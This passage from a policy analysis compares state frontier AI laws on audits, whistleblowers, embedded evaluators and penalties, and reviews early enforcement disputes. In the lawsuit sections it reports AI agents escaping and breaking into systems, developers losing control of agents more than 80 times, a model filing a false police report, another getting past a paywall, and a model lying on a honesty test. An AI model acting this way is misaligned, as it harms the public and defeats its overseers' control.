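Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first becomes one, whichever is later. The General Assembly set no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

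An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no safety researchers on staff could therefore qualify if it had contracted with such specialists before. The auditor does not have to be an accountant, and the state does not approve or license auditors for this work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

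The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it, report on new models, send summaries of internal risks to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe and explain any material departures. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority.

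Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident. The auditor would look at incidents only as far as the framework describes how the company finds and handles them. This is a strange gap, because an auditor already reading the company's test records would be well placed to notice an unreported incident.

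An audit of compliance also doesn't establish that a model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to spend two weeks before each release testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can check the dates, read the results and confirm that the right executive approved them. If the tests were too weak to reveal the danger, the developer has still complied, and the auditor has no duty to comment.

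The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes how American Airlines shared its flight-booking program with other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president defended this as the reason for building the system, so an audit of whether the program followed company policy would have found nothing wrong.

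Compliance audits are still worth having. The central duty in all three states is to follow a published framework, and an attorney general who sees only the published version has little way of knowing whether a company follows it. The audits will give Illinois regular evidence of whether companies do, and the review of internal controls may reveal weak management even at a company that has technically complied.

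The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's public documents. But the statute does not mention access to models or interviews with staff. An auditor who wanted to repeat a safety test would have to argue that "materials" includes the model, or persuade the company to allow the test.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the statute entitles them only to a redacted version. The Act also exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

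### New York's oversight office

New York will rely on officials instead of hired auditors. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will monitor compliance with the RAISE Act and can write rules to carry it out. The department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it may seek a similar role in AI.

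A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other details change. The statement gives the office the names of the principal owners and a contact for inquiries. It is less useful for finding companies that should be covered, because companies will file only if they accept that they count as large frontier developers.

A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, may have to pay $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file. The department will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, which may put more pressure on a well-known company than the fine does.

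The developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, which could let it hire engineers without competing with schools and hospitals for tax money. The companies cannot choose or dismiss the officials they pay for, so this avoids the main conflict of interest in a private audit.

The office's weakness is that it will get much of its information from the companies. They will write the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, and New York does not require audits of either. The office might use its rulemaking power to require more detail about outside testing, but requiring companies to hire auditors would invite a lawsuit, since the legislature did not enact that duty.

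From January 2027, Illinois will also require developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, with yearly renewal. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own at least half of it, and few listed technology companies have such an owner.

### California's two laws on auditors

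Governor Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a way for the state to recognize expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register that some auditors must join.

SB 813 calls a recognized auditor an "independent verification organization". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these organizations and procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

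No company has to hire one of these organizations. A company might do so for its reputation, or because a court may treat an audit done to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Customers or insurers might also ask for an audit.

The July version of the bill was more ambitious and would have set up a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards for AI systems, one for compliance with state law and one for safety well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields from healthcare to transportation. TechNet, a trade group, warned that companies might face conflicting standards, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes. Legislators dropped the commission. The Chamber's objection was fair for such a broad task, but it would have been weaker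 if the commission had dealt only with frontier models. As enacted, SB 813 lets the state judge whether an auditor is competent but does not require it to decide how safe a model should be.

SB 813 only partly carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. The panel called outside assessment essential, while the bill lets each company decide whether to have one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* nevertheless presents his bill as carrying out the recommendation.

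AB 1405 is stricter because it restricts who may sell certain audits. By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open a register of AI auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and the procedures it follows. Registration does not involve an examination. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond.

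The independence rules in AB 1405 go further than those in Illinois. They forbid business and employment ties that would impair an auditor's judgment, as well as financial ones. A firm may not audit its own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not discuss a job with the company during the audit.

An earlier version, which the California Legislature's *AB 1405* summarizes, would also have barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not. An auditor could open job negotiations with the company within days of finishing a report and join it soon afterward. This is a weakness because the field has few experts and a frontier developer is an obvious next employer for them.

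Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards do not have to meet these independence rules separately. That is sensible for conflicts of interest, which accountants have long had to manage. It is less reassuring about technical competence, because accounting standards do not cover how to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Illinois should copy AB 1405's requirement that auditors describe the limits of their audits, including important gaps in the evidence or access they received. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but readers would have to work out what was missing.

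Neither law will do much about frontier developers until California requires audits of them. The timing doesn't help Illinois either, because California's criteria for expert auditors are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the register of auditors may not open until a year later. The register probably won't cover the Illinois audits anyway, because auditors must list the California laws under which they work.

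### Employees who report dangers

An audit happens once a year, but an employee may notice a problem the day it starts. When SB 53 became law, the Governor of California (2025) described it as protecting whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, but it covers far fewer people than that description suggests.

California and Illinois both define a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is covered, and a security engineer who guards the model weights probably is too. An engineer who maintains the training computers is probably not covered, even if they are the first to see that a model has tampered with its logs. Contractors are not covered either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,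 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

Employees outside the definition still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, so the engineer could report that the company had broken its own framework. But a special protection matters most for employees who report dangers that break no law. Companies write their own safety standards under SB 53, so a model could be dangerous without the company having violated anything.

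Illinois's statute specifies that employees outside the definition keep their rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's detailed summary of the New York law lists no whistleblower protection, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general labor law.

In Illinois, even a covered employee is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the emergency management agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include legislators or journalists.

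The Illinois General Assembly also required large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. California requires a similar process. These rules make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, but an employee who does not trust the directors would still need to report outside the company.

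Outside auditors and testers have the weakest whistleblower protection. SB 53 does not cover them, and AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff only when they report misconduct by the auditing firm. Neither law would protect an auditor or tester who reported a developer for hiding a dangerous result. This is hard to justify, since companies hire these people to look for problems.

### The access that companies already give

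Outside evaluators have had access to material that no state law would entitle an auditor to see. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

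METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which the company argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. An evaluator with that access can question the company's reasoning, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do.

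A company that voluntarily gives evaluators access can attach conditions to it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR was right to disclose this at the top of its post, but readers cannot know whether it would have written something different without the condition.

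The terms improved in the autumn, when Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access close to that of employees ("An update on independent evaluators", October 2026). Anthropic likened these embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

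In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's "Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing" (2025) had described outside assessment mainly as testing models and safeguards, whereas embedded assessors may be able to examine how the company itself works.

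| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The developer | Compliance with the framework and publication duties, and internal controls | The developer, which must publish a redacted report within 30 days |
| New York office | The state | Reports and summaries that developers file | The state |
| California's recognized auditors | The developer, if it wants one | Risks of an AI system, by the auditor's own methods | No duty to publish the assessment |
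| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The company's work, with access close to an employee's | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and the assessors, by agreement | Subjects within an agreed scope | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact and request delays |

A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing evaluators' access when it became inconvenient. Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause in February 2026, and it could end its arrangement with METR too. A company would be most tempted to end such an arrangement when the evaluator was about to report something damaging, which is when the public would most need the report. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to have an audit every year, whatever the last one found.

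A law would also cover companies that do not volunteer, such as xAI, which was not among the four participants in METR's pilot. It could set the scope of an investigation in advance, and an auditor with legal powers would not have to agree to leave questions out. METR and Redwood Research did so when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, agreeing not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

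An audit requirement could also lead companies to disclose less. A company may share more with a trusted evaluator than with an auditor whose report goes to the Attorney General, and once the law sets a minimum, the company's lawyers may advise it to provide no more. This is a reason to write a strong duty, because a weak one might replace some of the deeper voluntary work with a narrow check of documents.

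Anthropic itself has proposed a stronger duty. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency", and the company published a proposal that the Assembly committee's analysis quotes at length. Under it, independent evaluators would get the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish their view of whether the developer had judged its risks correctly. This comes much closer to a safety audit than Illinois's law does. California's AB 1 would require embedded evaluators, and the Great American AI Act includes audits at the federal level.

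### Who pays and who chooses

In Illinois, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result prevents the most blatant kind of pressure, but the developer can still switch auditors the next year, and an auditor with only a few possible clients has a strong reason not to lose one.

Financial auditors face the same conflict. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Illinois has no such body for AI auditors, and the state neither selects them nor checks their work. The Act's main penalty clause applies to developers, and the Act sets no penalty for careless auditing. An auditor that approved everything would still risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

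The Illinois rules are also unclear about what counts as a "financial interest." Owning shares in the developer clearly does, but a separate consulting contract worth more than the audit might not. California's ban on business ties would be more likely to cover such a contract. Illinois does require the audit report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

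A better arrangement would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The state could collect a fee from each company, as New York will do for its office, and use it to pay auditors chosen by officials. Anthropic's proposal similarly includes government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. The companies would still pay, but an auditor would no longer need to please the company it was examining. Officials might choose badly or favor cheap firms, so the state would also need staff who could recognize good work.

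### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. Anyone with deep access to a frontier developer could leak information that helps a foreign government steal its model weights. A full account of how a company blocks dangerous biological requests would also help someone trying to get around those safeguards. Evaluators such as METR work for several rival companies, so even an honest evaluator might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

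Illinois deals with these concerns by letting the developer impose security rules. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises, restrict their note-taking and forbid them to copy or keep anything. These precautions are reasonable for model weights or the details of a biological safeguard, but they could ruin an audit if applied to everything. An auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to support a finding that the company disputes, or to show later that the work was thorough.

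They would also clash with California's rules. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years. If California later required audits of frontier developers, a firm doing one audit for both states might have to keep papers for California that the developer had forbidden it to retain in Illinois. Legislators could solve this by letting the developer store the papers securely and giving the auditor and the state a right to see them.

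Redactions are harder to judge, because the public cannot tell whether the missing text was a trade secret or just embarrassing. METR's pilot report addressed this by stating that, except where noted, the companies had not held back any redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Anthropic's proposal would likewise have evaluators comment on whether a company's redactions were appropriate. Illinois lets the developer redact the audit report and explain why, but does not require the auditor to say whether the redactions hide anything important. The state could add that requirement without exposing any secrets.

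### Are there enough auditors?

In opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the current supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They cited a lack of standard procedures, rules on auditors' conduct and resources for such complex work. The Assembly committee took this seriously, suggesting in its analysis that California had not enacted an audit requirement, despite several attempts, mainly because it lacked a framework for auditors.

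The shortage of standards directly affects Illinois. Auditors of company accounts have "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed equivalents for frontier AI frameworks. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same company had "substantially complied", especially if its framework was vague.

The shortage of auditors may be less serious for frontier models than the trade groups implied. They were objecting to a bill that covers many kinds of AI system. Few companies are large frontier developers, so Illinois may need only five or ten audits in the first year of audits. Accounting firms can do the ordinary auditing, such as checking who approved a decision, and hire specialists for the technical questions.

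The specialists could still be hard to find, because many of the best known already work with the companies. METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, and three other evaluators have agreements with OpenAI. If one of them helped a developer assess its risks and then audited that assessment, it would be checking its own work. California's rules forbid registered auditors from doing this, but Illinois's do not mention it. Strict independence rules may exclude some of the people who know most about these models, at least until more organizations enter the field.

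Requiring audits by law is probably the best way to attract frontier AI auditors. Audit firms have little reason to train them while AI companies can decline to hire any. Illinois has set a fixed date for its audit requirement, which gives the firms about a year to prepare. California's legislators gave up the same incentive when they deleted the audit requirement from SB 53.

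## What are the penalties, and what did the first year show?

A large frontier developer that breaks California's SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois will allow up to $3 million for violations after the first once their laws take effect. As of early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced any penalty under SB 53. His November suit against OpenAI over its models' break-ins relied on older, more general laws.

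### Who can sue, and for how much

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Each later violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties, including the yearly audit, a year later |

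Under the *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, a large developer can face a penalty if it does not publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or does not follow its own framework. The amount depends on the violation's severity, so a late document would probably cost far less than $1 million.

New York's legislature first set the maximum penalty at $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. The March 2026 amendment cut these amounts to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster noted. Illinois adopted the same lower amounts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

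California's penalty section does not specify how to count violations. A developer that skipped four quarterly summaries of internal risk would probably have committed four violations and could owe up to $4 million. Releasing a model without running a promised test might count as only one violation, however many people used the model.

Members of the public cannot sue under these provisions. New York's law expressly rules out private suits, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* found that the Illinois bill did not create a right to bring them. Someone injured by a model would have to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence. SB 53 makes an exception for whistleblowers, who can sue a developer that violates their rights and recover their legal fees. But the only other relief a court can grant them is an injunction, according to Regulatory Oversight's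 *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). An employee seeking compensation for a lost job would need to rely on another law.

### Would a fine change what a company does?

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue line, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. New York's original maximum of $30 million would have been 0.06% of the larger company's revenue, so it would also have been a small penalty for the biggest developers.

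Delaying a release can cost a company much more than the fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $960 million a week. If waiting a week to finish a safety test cost it 1% of that, it would lose $9.6 million, more than nine times California's maximum fine for one violation. If the fine were its only reason to wait, the company would release the model without finishing the test.

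If a court found that a developer had broken its own safety promises, the developer could also lose customers, especially banks and governments that have to justify their choice of supplier. A company that kept breaking the law would give legislators a reason to replace disclosure requirements with stricter rules.

The documents that SB 53 requires could also matter in later lawsuits. A framework records what a company said it would do. If the company ignored it, people harmed by its model might be able to use that as evidence that the company was careless. Such a lawsuit could cost the company far more than $1 million, but only after the harm had occurred.

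As long as companies write their own rules, a $100 million fine for breaking them would pressure companies to understate what their models can do, and would give lawyers another reason to keep the rules vague. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, on similar pressure there. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had them could have forced a costly slowdown, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. The stronger penalties in newer bills would therefore work best alongside minimum standards and outside checks.

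### Which companies published frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for California's SB 53, and OpenAI published one in May 2026. Google and xAI already had frameworks before the law took effect. The major American developers had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to adopt and follow such frameworks, so the frameworks' existence is not evidence that the law worked.

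The law may have done more to change which promises companies are willing to make binding. Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. This criticism comes from The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and campaigns for stronger rules, but it is consistent with the incentive for companies with two documents to leave stronger promises out of the binding one.

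California, unlike New York, does not require developers to file a disclosure statement, so the public has no official list of the companies that should have published a framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, a label its Preparedness Framework uses for models that could help cause significant harm through hacking.

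The Midas Project said the label should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke a commitment that SB 53 made legally binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

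OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used indirect tests instead. The Midas Project argued that these tests could not rule out such autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on measures of how well AI completes tasks by itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler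 reached the same conclusion.

The timing of OpenAI's explanation weakens its defense. OpenAI explained its narrower reading of the framework in the system card it published with the model. If OpenAI thought the framework was unclear, SB 53 would have allowed it to amend the framework before the release. Still, agreement among critics does not settle what the framework meant, and no court has decided the question.

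A court would first have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53. If it was, and the court read it as The Midas Project did, OpenAI's sincere belief in a different reading might not excuse the company. The law's good-faith exception applies to false statements, and the penalty section has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. A court might still set a lower penalty if OpenAI had acted in good faith.

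The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court under SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials examined and rejected the complaint, are still investigating it, or never opened a case.

A similar complaint would be harder to make today, because critics would have less specific wording to cite. The framework that OpenAI published in May for the California law does not assign particular safeguards to each level of risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can choose their own plan and change it as needed.

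### Complaints about Google and xAI

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new risk evaluation when an update materially improves performance. Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluation of that model applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests.

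A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model, so people had used the model for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. Even if Gallagher is right, Google might have tested the model privately before release. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could have checked this quickly.

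The accusation against xAI involves a clearer rule. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 could not have penalized that release because it took effect the following January. The case still shows that a numerical limit makes a possible breach much easier to spot, although a company can dispute which models the limit covers.

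### Why California sued OpenAI under older laws

Early in the year, Bonta began expanding his office's AI expertise through a program that The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) called an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". On November 16, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two grounds on its first page. They are the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the community shares.

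Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 covers similar conduct, namely false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow a published framework. It does not cover internal policies that a company left out of its framework, but those policies can still be evidence in a suit about unfair or misleading conduct.

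According to the state's allegations, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so the state learned the larger number through an investigation rather than the new reporting system.

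California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has yet to test either side's account.

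The older laws give the state remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not provide. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading statement.

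Under general laws, though, Bonta has to persuade a court that careless testing of an AI model is an unfair practice or a public nuisance, which is harder than showing that a company missed a filing deadline. The case could take years. SB 53 might still help the state, because breaking it might count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law.

Other states investigated OpenAI without a frontier AI law. On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to the company about possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI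 and Sam Altman*, 2026). These states could act once the attack was public, but they had no law requiring OpenAI to explain beforehand how it would manage the risks of its tests.

### The nonprofit suit to stop new models

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They went further than Bonta, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

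The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the unfair competition law. SB 53 would not have helped the Fund, because only the Attorney General can enforce its penalties and it gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. The complaint cites the Hugging Face attack and a series of later incidents. In one, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, a model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

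The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs who use the unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be difficult for advocacy groups. The companies can also argue that California considered a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in 2024 and chose disclosure instead, so a judge should not impose something much stricter. The incidents the nonprofits cite might support an order for safer testing, but an order to stop all new models would require much stronger evidence.

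The nonprofits can answer the argument about the legislature's choice by citing the findings in *California SB 53* (2025). Legislators wrote there that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and they did not treat publishing a framework as a substitute for that care. This could help the nonprofits argue that a company can comply with SB 53 and still act unfairly, but it does not establish that the remedy should be a halt to development.

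### What nobody has measured yet

California's reporting office has disclosed very little. Its official did not say at the August hearing whether any company had filed a report. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

The first official figures are due soon. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, as ZwillGen explains, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblower reports. If the incident report lists no cases, readers will not know whether nothing met the narrow definition or companies failed to report incidents that did. A large number would be ambiguous too, since it could mean more accidents or more honest reporting.

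Researchers do not yet know whether frameworks make models safer. According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts guided, found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain. The report also found few outside assessments of whether companies followed them. Those frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect, so the finding is a reason for caution about the law's approach but does not show how the law performed in its first year.

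Researchers could measure some of the law's effects fairly easily. They could grade the documents written for SB 53 against the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied in 2025, and see whether companies now promise more or less. They could also compare system cards from before and after January 2026 to see whether companies test more thoroughly or involve more outside evaluators. An improvement might still have other causes, such as the break-ins or pressure from customers. Comparing companies covered by the law with similar companies that aren't would help isolate the law's effect, but very few companies train models at this scale.

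Whether companies follow their frameworks is harder to measure from public documents, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. In their November review of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Much of the most useful evidence so far has come from company disclosures, outside investigators and the Attorney General's subpoenas, none of which SB 53 required.

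## What has the federal government done?

The federal government has imposed one binding reporting duty on developers of the most powerful AI models, through an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. Since then it has relied on voluntary testing and, in 2026, informal pressure on companies over which models they release. Members of Congress have written several bills that go further than any state law, but none has become law.

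### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. To bind private companies, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defense. In Section 4.2 of the order, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop large enough models.

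These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected training runs from attack, who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

The threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure the states later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genetic code, it was 10^23, a thousandth as much. That lower threshold could have covered some of the specialized protein-design models that the state laws probably miss. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At that speed, a cluster would take less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

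Officials could therefore learn about a model before it was built, whereas California requires a report on a particular model only at its release. But the public saw none of these reports, and the order did not require models to meet any safety standard.

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations came out a month after the revocation, so the reporting duty ended just before the models it was written for began to appear. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's AI safety work. SB 53 is a statute, so a governor could not revoke it in the same way.

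### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, the same month Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

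A developer that did not take part could not release its model. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. However, a developer would have to submit to the tests but would not have to pass them. The Energy Secretary would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

The department is a sensible place to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, since its scientists can compare the model's answers with classified information. But collecting the weights of several companies' best models would create an attractive target for foreign spies. The bill has not become law.

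### The Great American AI Act

The next major proposal came from the House on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Like the state laws, it would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported. The draft also included outside audits and whistleblower protections (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*).

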